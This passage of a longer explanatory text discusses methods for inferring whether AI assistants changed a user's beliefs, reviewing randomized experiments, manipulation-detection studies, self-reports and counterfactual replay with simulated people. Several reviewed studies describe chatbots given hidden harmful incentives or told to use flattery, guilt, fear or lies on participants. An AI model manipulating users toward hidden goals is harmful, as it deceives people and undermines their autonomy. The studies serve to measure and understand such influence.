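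Counting warm replies over a whole conversation doesn't help, because every extra warm reply brings its extra facts with it.

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) discuss an earlier experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. Each voter saw up to four biographies, chosen at random from 1,246. Biographies that mentioned military service tended to get higher ratings, but they could also differ from the others in length, education and family details.

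Having a language model write new biographies does not remove this problem. Models learn which features go together in real texts, so a request to add military service may change other details as well. Imai and Nakamura propose the following procedure:

1. Randomly assign prompts that ask an open model for biographies with or without military service, and show each text to a randomly chosen person.
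2. Save the model's internal representation of each text, meaning the numbers it computes while producing the text.
3. Train a neural network to find what else in those numbers predicts people's ratings.
4. Compare biographies with and without military service that are similar in those other respects.

When they applied their method to the candidate experiment, they found that military service affected ratings on average. The method assumes the feature is separable, meaning a text could have it or lack it while everything else relevant stays the same. This is plausible for military service but can be doubtful for a chatbot's replies, because an assistant can hardly correct Marta's facts without also disagreeing with her.

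Imai and Nakamura's procedure also requires access to the model's internal numbers and a setting that makes its output deterministic. They recommend avoiding models with memory. An outside analyst with a log from a commercial assistant usually can't meet these requirements.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, extend the approach to sequences of features. In a randomized experiment about the Hong Kong protests, they found that a feature's effect depended heavily on its position in the text. A reassuring sentence might likewise have a different effect before the traffic figures than after them.

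Exact texts rarely recur, so Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search for the feature with the largest effect on the outcome. Their running example is an instructor who wants to know which features of her course description would attract more students. The method scores how strongly each text displays a possible feature, then estimates what would happen if high-scoring texts became more common, using only texts that actually occurred. Applied to chatbot replies, this could suggest which kinds of reply are worth testing. The analyst would still have to work out what the feature means and adjust for everything that affects both the replies and people's beliefs.

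### Randomizing replies at chosen turns

Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing individual messages during the conversation. For Marta's question, an experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers define an eligible moment, such as the first time a user asks whether the scheme will increase traffic.
2. The system prepares two replies that fit the conversation so far, one with the traffic figures and one without.
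3. A random number generator outside the model chooses which reply to send.
4. The conversation continues normally, and the researchers later ask about the user's support for the scheme.

An outside generator is important because a model can be bad at choosing randomly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model's simulated coin came up heads 85% of the time.

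This design guarantees sequential ignorability at the chosen moment, even if the log is incomplete, and positivity for the two replies. The histories need not match, because chance makes the two groups comparable on average. The design also removes the confounding that Fresh and Shin worry remains after holding the history fixed, because a choice made by an outside generator cannot depend on a user's hidden traits. Bundling remains a problem, since the two replies may differ in more than the traffic figures. The result also applies only to eligible moments and could differ for people who never ask about traffic.

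Single messages probably have small effects, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose 52% of people who get the figures support the scheme a week later, compared with 48% of the others. With 2,000 conversations, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, which is larger than the 4-point effect. With 10,000, it would be about 2 points.

Fresh and Shin also discuss limiting the conversation to a fixed set of messages so that histories recur. If both sides choose from three options each time, two exchanges produce only 81 possible histories. But such a restricted conversation would not be much like Marta's conversations with her assistant.

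Repeated randomization can provide more information about one person. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants in a 30-day study got one motivational message a day. Each day, one of five methods was randomly chosen to produce the message, so researchers could compare the methods within the same person. For Marta, the assistant could randomize its replies at dozens of moments and ask for her opinion after each. This might show which kinds of reply tend to change her opinion, as long as the effect of one reply doesn't carry over to the next, which is a strong assumption for beliefs.

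None of this would show what the reply in the sixth week did, because nobody randomized it. An experiment on other people could at most give a range for the probability of necessity, which here is the probability that Marta would not support the scheme without that reply. If she closely resembled the participants, the figures of 52% and 48% would put that probability between 0.08 and 1.

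## Reading influence from transcripts and from people's own accounts

Marta's log is already recorded, so nobody can now randomize the reply about traffic. An investigator can still search the transcript for signs of manipulation, ask a language model to estimate how much her beliefs changed, or ask Marta herself. Researchers have compared the results of such methods with the ratings people gave before and after hearing from an AI system.

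### Advice with a hidden purpose

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after 5 to 10 turns. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

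The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six chatbot versions. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on AI, two had a prosocial hidden incentive, and two gave balanced advice. One version in each pair also used the participant's personal profile. At every turn, the versions with a hidden incentive received three randomly drawn tactics, such as flattery, guilt or fear of missing out, and could use one or none.

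Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, ignoring direction. Rises and falls mostly cancelled out, presumably in part because the harmful and prosocial versions pushed in opposite directions. Shen and colleagues' reported effect size implies an average rise of about 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found almost the same average change, 15.8 points.

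### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to belief change

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using instructions from earlier research for detecting lies, manipulation and persuasion in text. They then compared the nine resulting scores with the size of each person's belief shift. A general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 had the strongest correlation, at 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's ranks by size of shift. The other eight correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

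Shen and colleagues point out that these tools may still detect manipulative language well, since a manipulative message can fail and a subtle one can succeed. But two trained human annotators also disagreed about what was in the text, naming the same tactic in only 55% of 98 turns. They gave the same score to about a third of 17 whole conversations when rating how manipulative each was on a five-point scale.

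These correlations don't show whether manipulation works, because a chatbot may choose its tactics in response to the person. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, because they randomized the chatbot's instructions. Their experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. One version of Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read cards that favoured one side.

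In the policy experiments, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of responses from the first version and 8.8% from the second. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. The instructions did make the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences in finance and at reversing their preferences in health.

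Akbulut and colleagues also found less belief change in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations with attacks on other groups. But the model may have used appeals to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

### Asking a model to predict the second rating

Shen and colleagues next gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked each model to predict the second rating. In some runs, the models also received the participant's profile, including age, work, personality scores and moral values. The table compares the models' forecasts with the simple prediction that no one's rating would change. The last two columns show forecasts made without the profile.

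| Forecaster | Correlation with actual shift | Correlation with profile added | Average size of error (points) | Average predicted minus actual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 0.453 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 0.430 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 0.410 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 15.6 | −0.1 |
| Nobody changes | none | none | 15.7 | −3.3 |

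A correlation of 0.46 explains about 21% of the variation in belief shifts (0.46 squared). Profiles hardly helped any model except DeepSeek's.

GPT-4o's average error was only 1.4 points lower than that of a rule predicting that nobody changes, and two of the models had a higher average error than the rule. The models look somewhat better on root mean square error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Theirs ranged from 20.0 to 21.9 points, while the rule's would be about 22.6. Even GPT-4o's forecast for one person could easily be off by 30 points.

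The last column can be misleading. Shen and colleagues describe some models as overpredicting the shift and others as underpredicting it, but a positive error means only that the predicted change was higher on the scale than the actual change. If someone's rating falls by 10 points and a model predicts a fall of 5, the error is +5, although the model underestimated how much the person moved.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from the conversations. They knew the first rating, and a first rating predicts the shift to some extent by itself. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but can fall by 95. If ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, then:

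correlation of first rating with shift = −(standard deviation of shift) / (2 × standard deviation of ratings)

Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. With the shifts in PUPPET, the formula gives −22.4/58, or about −0.39. A forecaster who never read the conversation could therefore do about as well as the weakest model by predicting that high ratings fall and low ones rise. The actual spread of ratings in PUPPET may differ. Shen and colleagues report no forecast from the first rating alone, and comparing the models with one would show what the transcripts added.

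### Why a perfect forecast would not be a causal effect

Even if a better model correctly predicted from Marta's log that her support would rise from 35 to 70, we would learn only her belief shift, which we already know from her two ratings. We still wouldn't know where her support would have ended up without the conversations.

A forecaster may even predict a person's beliefs accurately because of evidence that the chatbot was not responsible for changing them. If Marta writes to the assistant, "My neighbour showed me the plans last night and I'm nearly convinced," a reader will expect a higher rating from her. To estimate the assistant's effect, a model would also have to predict her rating after different replies, which requires something closer to a turn-by-turn simulation of Marta.

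Part of any measured belief shift is noise, because people don't remember exactly where they put a slider and can interpret a vague statement slightly differently the second time they read it. Suppose PUPPET's ratings were as stable as those in the control group of the voice-chatbot experiment (a correlation of 0.94) and scattered evenly over the scale. Two ratings of an unchanged belief would still typically differ by about 8 points, half the average change Shen and colleagues measured.

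Noise also limits any forecaster's score. If half the variation in measured shifts were random, someone who knew every person's true change of belief could reach a correlation of only about 0.71. The detectors and models may therefore be somewhat better at recognizing real changes than their scores suggest.

Extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the average, because an unusually high or low answer often contains some error in that direction. If the average rating is 50 and two ratings of an unchanged belief correlate at 0.8, the expected second rating is:

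50 + 0.8 × (first rating − 50)

Someone who first answered 90 would be expected to answer 82 the next time. Marta first answered 35, so she would be expected to answer 38, and drift explains only about 3 points of her 35-point change. Random variation alone is also unlikely to explain a change this large. The more serious possibility is that she really changed her mind but would have done so without the chatbots.

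PUPPET cannot show how often that happened because every participant had a conversation. The balanced chatbots are a useful comparison for studying hidden incentives, but they also discussed the topic and could have changed people's minds.

The random assignment does support one causal conclusion, that giving the chatbot a harmful incentive multiplied people's odds of moving towards the harmful belief by 2.01. Shen and colleagues call people in the harmful-incentive group "twice as likely" to move that way, but doubling the odds does not double the probability. If 30 in 100 people would have moved towards the harmful belief without the incentive, an odds ratio of 2.01 means that about 46 in 100 moved with it. The relative risk is then about 1.5, which is less than the doubled-risk rule requires, and the probability of necessity for someone who moved could be as low as 0.35.

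### How influenced people think they were

Marta may know things about her change of mind that no transcript contains. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured both how much people's beliefs shifted and how much people felt they had been influenced. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. They rated a claim, read a short AI-written response, and rated the claim again. Then they rated from 0 to 100 how much the response had influenced their decision.

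In the opinion task, the AI's response was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's first answer. Drift towards the middle would therefore count as movement towards the AI's position in half the trials and away from it in the other half, so it is unlikely to explain the average shift of 10.9 points towards that position.

| Trials | Average shift towards the AI's position | Average self-rated influence |
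|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Assertive tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

The two measures rose and fell together across these groups. More detailed responses also produced a larger shift and a stronger sense of influence. But Wu and colleagues don't report how closely the measures agreed within individual trials. Among people who read the hesitant responses, those who shifted most could have given the lowest influence ratings without changing the averages.

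One result suggests that how influenced people feel can differ from how much they change their positions. Participants felt about equally influenced by neutral and assertive responses, but only neutral responses made them significantly more likely to switch sides than hesitant responses did.

Someone who already agreed with the AI and felt reassured by it could also sincerely report that it strongly influenced their decision, even if they didn't change their rating. Participants left their rating unchanged in 22.1% of trials.

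In 9.8% of trials, participants misidentified the side the AI had taken in what they had just read. These errors help explain why 19.3% of trials ended with a shift away from the AI's actual position. When Wu and colleagues measured shifts against the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share fell to 12.2%.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, participants noticed that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, but they greatly underestimated the measured change. Most of that change came from shifts in the chatbot's opinion, so this is only indirect evidence about how well people notice changes in their own opinions.

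Shen and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words whether their view had shifted and what had influenced it. They don't report how those answers compared with the ratings, but they have released the dataset, and making that comparison would be a good use of it.

### Can people see why they changed their minds?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

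They also described an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students gave their opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools. The students then discussed the issue in groups where a student working with the researchers argued against the others. Many changed their views. Afterwards they remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been, and they did not think the discussion had changed their minds.

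Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by picking a plausible cause, so their explanations are right when that cause happens to be the real one. As evidence, they cited cases in which outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the people involved.

This could account for the pattern in Wu and colleagues' results. Participants may have noticed the detailed, factual responses influencing them, or they may have assumed that such responses are influential. Researchers could test this by showing the trials to outsiders and asking them to guess how much each participant was influenced. If the outsiders' guesses matched the measured shifts as well as the participants' own ratings did, participants would seem to have no special insight into how they were influenced.

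Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that the original claim was too sweeping. They argued that the experiments often expected people to report a difference between groups when each person had seen only one group's conditions. In the stockings experiment, suppose 40 in 100 people chose the pair on the right, when 25 would have done so if position had no effect. Position may have changed the choice of only 15 of those 40. The other 25 would then be correct to deny that it had affected their choice, even though the average effect is real.

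In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they think, but are much less reliable when asked later why they did something, because they have to reconstruct or infer the answer.

These replies make it reasonable to take some testimony seriously, but they don't show whether Marta's is reliable. When she says the assistant convinced her, she may be remembering the moment an answer removed her doubts. Or she may be choosing the most obvious explanation, because the assistant wrote at length about the scheme while her neighbour made only a few remarks. Someone who likes to think of herself as independent might make the opposite mistake and deny a real influence.

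### What Marta's own account can add

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that outsiders do not, including their personal history and what they were paying attention to. Marta can therefore report facts that help identify the cause, even if she is poor at identifying it herself.

For example, she can say what she read. If she stopped after the first line of the assistant's answer, the traffic figures further down cannot have persuaded her directly. Her log might support her account. If she replied to a 600-word answer after four seconds, she probably hadn't read it all. We would learn less from knowing that she did read the figures, since people read many things that don't change their minds.

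She can also say whether a message arguing for the scheme was her own opinion or a draft for a debate at work.

Her account of when a doubt or a new interest began can help separate rival explanations. If she started to like the scheme when her neighbour showed her the plans, two days before she first asked an AI system about it, the system cannot have started the change, though it could still have strengthened it. An investigator could check the date against her calendar or a text message to the neighbour, and ask the neighbour what they discussed.

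An analyst should be more cautious about Marta's memory of her earlier beliefs, as the busing experiment shows. The probability of necessity can depend heavily on whether a supporter started out opposed or in favour. If Marta had given no first rating and misremembered always having leaned towards the scheme, the analyst could wrongly conclude that the chatbots almost certainly made no difference to her support.

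Statements from the time are usually better evidence than explanations given months later, especially if she is involved in a lawsuit when she gives them. Suppose that, right after the assistant's reply, she typed, "I was worried about traffic, but I hadn't seen those figures." This would show that she had the doubt and noticed the answer, but not that the doubt had kept her from supporting the scheme, or that she would not have found the same figures in the local paper a week later.

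## Replaying a conversation with one message changed

Marta can describe what she read and when her doubts began, but she can't say what she would have believed if the assistant had answered her question about traffic differently. An investigator might therefore try counterfactual replay, which means rerunning the recorded exchange with one element changed or removed and comparing the results.

An investigator can rerun only the assistant's side of a conversation. A company that has kept the model, the prompt and the settings can send the assistant the same text again, or an altered version, as often as it likes. Marta can't return to the sixth week, so the investigator needs a model of her to simulate her side, and the result depends on how well that model predicts what she would have done.

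### Rerunning the system

An exact rerun needs the complete original input. Because chance affects an assistant's wording, running that input 100 times is more informative than running it once. If the assistant gives the traffic figures in 90 of 100 runs after Marta's actual question and in 30 of 100 after a more neutral version, her wording made the figures much more likely.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, did something similar with questions that people had asked a game coach. Participants solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5 and then solved similar puzzles alone. Those who often explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone, and in Othello those who often asked for the next move tended to do worse. From these correlations, the researchers couldn't tell whether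 a player's wording had changed the assistant's replies, so they replayed individual questions:

1. They took a question that a participant had asked during the game.
2. A language model rewrote it in one respect. For example, "What would you recommend now?" became "How did b7 turn out?"
3. They gave both versions to the assistant, with the same conversation history and the same board.
4. They checked whether each reply described the position on the board or named the best move.

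The table shows the results for four assistants. The first change turned a question about the next move into one about the previous move. The second turned a question about a particular move ("Would a7 be a good move now?") into a request for the best move.

| Assistant | Replies that described the board, before and after the first change | Replies that named the best move, before and after the second change |
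|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

Both changes had effects in the same direction for every assistant, but the size of the effects varied a lot. Asking for the best move raised the share of direct answers by 55 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 for Claude Sonnet 5. An investigator who replayed Marta's question on a different model than she used might therefore badly misjudge the size of an effect, even with its direction right.

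The result for one question is also less certain than the average over many. In a larger set of 343 pairs, requesting the best move added a direct answer in 155 pairs and removed a direct answer in 10 pairs. Random variation between runs could account for some of the changes in both directions.

Li and colleagues limit their causal claim to the assistant's next reply. They did not show that a player who had asked a different question would have played better afterwards.

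Recommendation systems allow a similar replay over a longer period. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether YouTube steers people towards highly partisan videos or whether they would choose them anyway. For each real user, they programmed bots to watch the same videos the user had watched. One bot then continued to copy the user, while others chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules.

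On average, the bots that relied on the recommendations watched less partisan content than the bots that copied real users. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan content. In a second test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while homepage recommendations changed more slowly.

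These bots show what YouTube would have recommended, but a bot has no political opinions to change, so the study can't show what a user would have come to believe after watching the videos.

Rerunning the assistant could help distinguish between two of the possible explanations for Marta's log. If the assistant favours the scheme only when a question already leans that way, it may have been repeating her own opinion. If it also favours the scheme after neutral questions, her wording did not produce the slant. Neither result would show whether its answers changed her mind.

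### Three steps for replaying a person

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, describes how to calculate a counterfactual for a single case:

1. Infer the person's state from everything that happened, including the outcome.
2. Change the message and leave the inferred state as it is.
3. Predict what would have followed.

He calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. The first step makes the result a counterfactual about Marta instead of a forecast for someone like her. The counterfactual has to keep her persuasive neighbour, what he told her and how tired she was that evening, and change only the assistant's reply, whereas a forecast might or might not include such a neighbour.

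Suppose a person's belief rises from 40 to 62 after a message with a strength of 10, according to this simple model:

later belief = earlier belief + (susceptibility × strength of the message) + everything else

Susceptibility is the number of points the person moves for each unit of strength. At least two different people fit this record:

| Susceptibility | Effect of the message | Everything else | Belief with the message | Belief without it |
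|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 7 | 62 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17 | 62 | 57 |

The log fits both explanations equally well. An analyst who considered them equally likely before reading it would still do so afterward, and could report an average effect of 10 points, but that figure would come from the analyst's starting assumption and not from the log. A more detailed model of the mind would have the same problem unless something in the record distinguished a response to the message from a change that would have happened anyway.

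The third step is also harder for a conversation than for a single message. Without the traffic figures, Marta might have asked a different question next, and the assistant would have answered that instead. The investigator would have to alternate between a simulated Marta, who writes her messages, and the real assistant, which replies to them. An error in her first simulated message would affect everything after it.

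### Recording beliefs after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes PersuasionTrace, a research platform that combines conversations with real people and an attempt to simulate them. In the standard version, a volunteer discussed a proposition with GPT-5 for four turns. The volunteer rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message from GPT-5 and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the proposition if the first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Its messages had to stay under 300 characters, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

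The researchers looked for patterns in the ratings of 84 people who discussed the claim that social media are making people stupid. An algorithm sorted them into two groups. In one group, 44 people moved an average of 0.039 towards GPT-5's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 moved an average of 0.437, typically moving a long way early on and then drifting partly back. The average for all 84 is about 0.23, which describes neither group well.

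The researchers had set the algorithm to find two groups, and it would also have split a smooth range of changes in two, so this grouping doesn't establish that some people are persuadable and others are not. They acknowledge that the overall size of each person's change largely determined which group they fell into.

People who initially agreed more with the claim were more likely to be in the group that moved further. GPT-5 argued against the claim with them, so they had more room to move, and high ratings tend to drift down when people answer a second time. None of the 84 people had an unrelated chat for comparison. PersuasionTrace included such a control group in another analysis, but it had only nine people. Some of the 44-point change could therefore come from "everything else" in the simple model above.

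### A simulated person made of linked beliefs

The researchers represented the simulated person's mind as a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements, each with a probability, and rules for how believing one statement affects belief in another. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. They built networks for 27 propositions, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs in each. Language models proposed the related beliefs and links and supplied the probabilities, so the networks aren't based on the beliefs of particular participants.

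When the simulated person receives a message, three things happen:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It scores the direction of each argument, its relevance to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

For an argument that supports a belief, the update works like this:

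new odds = old odds × (1 + force × direction)

Force combines the argument's relevance with the simulated person's susceptibility to that type of argument. Direction runs from 0 for a neutral argument to 1 for one that fully supports the belief. Suppose the simulated person gives a statement a probability of 0.40, or odds of 0.67. An argument with a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises them to 0.93, or a probability of 0.48. A simulated person who responded only to emotion would remain at 0.40 after a purely logical argument, because the argument's force would be zero.

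This design suits Pearl's second and third steps, because an investigator can change a message and calculate what follows. It doesn't complete the first step for a real person. The simulated person's susceptibility comes from one of three preset types, which respond to logic, emotion or authority, and not from how a particular participant responded to earlier messages.

### Looking human and predicting a person

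The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to score how human the conversations and the ratings after each turn looked, from 0 to 100. The simulated person with the Bayesian network scored 81.3 on average, real people scored 80.0, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored 64.7. A language model that could read a description of the network but didn't use the update formula scored 64.2.

The plain model also reacted to messages in ways that seem implausible for a person. In one conversation about internet censorship, its belief went from 0.03 to 0.92 when the persuader just kept asserting its position in one sentence, but hardly changed when GPT-5 made actual arguments. In a comparison of six persuaders, the one that only asserted its position ranked second with the plain model, first with the model that had read about the network, and last with the Bayesian network. An investigator's choice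 of simulator could therefore determine which of two messages they consider more persuasive.

Even so, a high score for looking human only means that the judge model rated the conversation as plausible for somebody. In the example with a belief of 62, people with susceptibilities of 1.5 and 0.5 could write the same natural replies and give the same ratings. The judge model could not distinguish them, although the message affects the first person three times as much as the second.

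Li and colleagues tried to simulate whole players, but the simulated conversations matched real ones more closely in style than in how the assistant responded. Giving the models 14 examples of human messages raised the stylistic similarity between simulated and real messages from 0.88 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. But the assistant was less likely to name the best move when real players thought aloud (an odds ratio of 0.44) and more likely to when simulated players did (2.22). The researchers therefore replayed real players' questions to test causes.

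A better check is to compare a simulator's outcomes with those of real people. For this test, the 84 participants rated the main claim and the related beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers gave each simulator a participant's starting beliefs, ran the conversation three times, and compared the results with those of people who started with similar beliefs. The replay error is the average of the errors in the final belief about the main claim, the final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed.

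| Prediction based on | Average replay error |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.1429 |
| Language model with a description of the network | 0.1450 |
| Plain language model | 0.1454 |
| Other people with similar starting beliefs | 0.1507 |

An error of 0.14 is about 14 points out of 100. The Bayesian network had an error only a quarter of a point lower than the plain model's, although it had scored almost 17 points higher for looking human. The researchers describe this as a pilot signal because the differences are small and they had few human outcomes to compare with.

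The simulators also had smaller errors than predictions based on other people, but those predictions are easy to beat. Two people who start with the same beliefs can end far apart, and a prediction between them may be closer to each than they are to each other. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average gap between two random people is about 41% larger than the average gap between one person and the group average. Predicting the average outcome of similar people might have worked better than any of the simulators.

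The more serious limitation for counterfactual replay is that the test measures only how conversations ended. Two simulators with susceptibilities of 1.5 and 0.5 could both end at 62 with no error, yet estimate the message's effect as 15 and 5 points, respectively. The test included no real conversations with one message randomly changed, so it couldn't show which estimate was right.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, ran almost exactly the replay an investigator might want for Marta. They used a language model to infer, from 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, whether a user would support, oppose or be neutral towards the AI model being discussed. They then rewrote the last message sent by someone other than the user and repeated the inference. Adding supportive arguments clearly moved the simulated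 users towards support, while paraphrasing the message had little effect.

Before the rewriting, 77.6% of the simulated stances matched the labels a language model had assigned to what the users actually wrote. This figure measures agreement only for the original conversations, because the real users never saw the rewritten messages. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the changes in stance as properties of the simulation, not as evidence that real people would have changed their opinions.

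### Does asking after every message change the answer?

Frequent ratings show when someone's stated belief moved, but the questions themselves may influence the answers. PersuasionTrace warns that repeated questions can change behaviour and encourage people to keep their answers stable. Suppose someone gives a rating of 60 after the second message and is really at 66 after the third. If they answer 60 again to appear consistent, the record will show no response to the third message. Having to give a number after each message may also make a person think harder about the arguments and change their mind more than they otherwise would have.

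All participants in these conversations gave ratings at every turn, so the study can't show how much the repeated questions affected their answers. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to give ratings after each message and the other half to give them only at the beginning and end. If the two groups end with different average beliefs, the repeated questions caused the difference. This wouldn't catch every distortion, since people might give misleading answers during the conversation and still end with the same beliefs.

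Another option is to ask each person for only one extra rating, at a randomly chosen turn. This would show how the group's average belief develops while interrupting people less. But it would record less about how each person's belief changes, which an analyst needs to know to infer susceptibility.

A simulator trained on people who kept reporting their beliefs on a slider may be a poor model of Marta, because she had no slider and simply read the replies and asked another question.

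### How well do simulated people answer as particular people?

A simulator of Marta would need information about her in particular, as well as a general theory of persuasion. Researchers have tried to build models of specific people, often called digital twins, by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and prompting it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test in this section, covering 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies. The researchers built digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then compared the twins' answers in new studies with the answers the same people gave. They scored accuracy from 0, the largest possible error on the answer scale, to 1, a perfect match. If a person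 answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the accuracy would be 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers without a language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Random answers score quite well on this measure because they often land near the real answer by chance. The twins with all the data scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but a model given no information about the person scored 0.105 higher. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts made no detectable difference to accuracy. The answers did help predict who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation of 0.20 was weak, and correlations were lower for political questions.

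The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. If their reactions to messages vary less too, replay would tend to make everyone look similarly persuadable, which would hide the differences in susceptibility we need to know about.

One experiment is more relevant to replay than these averages because it tested how people respond when a choice is presented differently. People often keep a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. A simulated Marta might likewise reproduce published findings about persuasion but be unable to predict how the real Marta would react to a new reply.

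The main results came from GPT-4.1. The other models Peng and colleagues tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall, but newer models may.

Some results from 2026 are more favourable. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. Part of this difference may come from the test questions. The held-back questions were from the same survey, so a model could often work out an answer about someone's job or household from their other answers, whereas the twins built by Peng and colleagues had to answer questions from entirely new studies.

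Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study in which Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The researchers divided the twins' accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On a general social survey, the twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models that had only demographic information. They scored lower, 0.66, on games in which people made economic decisions. These results suggest that a long conversation can contain useful information about an individual. However, predicting a person's existing opinion is different from predicting how an argument will affect it.

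A study of messages about quitting smoking provides a closer comparison. In Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, 301 young smokers each rated 10 messages drawn at random from 124. Language models serving as digital twins received a profile of each person and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three. The best of these models predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what people were rating. Language models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time.

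Some of this improvement may come from learning how generously a person rates messages. If someone gives every message a 4, a twin that always predicts 4 will be perfectly accurate, even though its predictions can't show which message would help that person more. Replay would require predicting the difference between the same person's responses to two messages. The ratings in this study also measured how helpful people found the messages, not whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs or smoking.

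### When the simulated person already knows the ending

A simulator can also fail because its description of a person includes the result of the conversation. Developers often train simulated users by labelling entire recorded conversations, for example as "frustrated customer", and teaching a model to write messages that fit the label. But the chatbot in the recording may have caused the frustration, so a customer simulated from that label may stay frustrated even with a much better chatbot.

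*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that recommends products. The old system recommends each of two items half the time. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time it is recommended and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. If a simulator learns from conversations labelled by whether the customer bought something, it will treat half its simulated customers as buyers from the start. With a new system that always recommends the better item, 80% of real customers would buy, but still only 50% of simulated ones.

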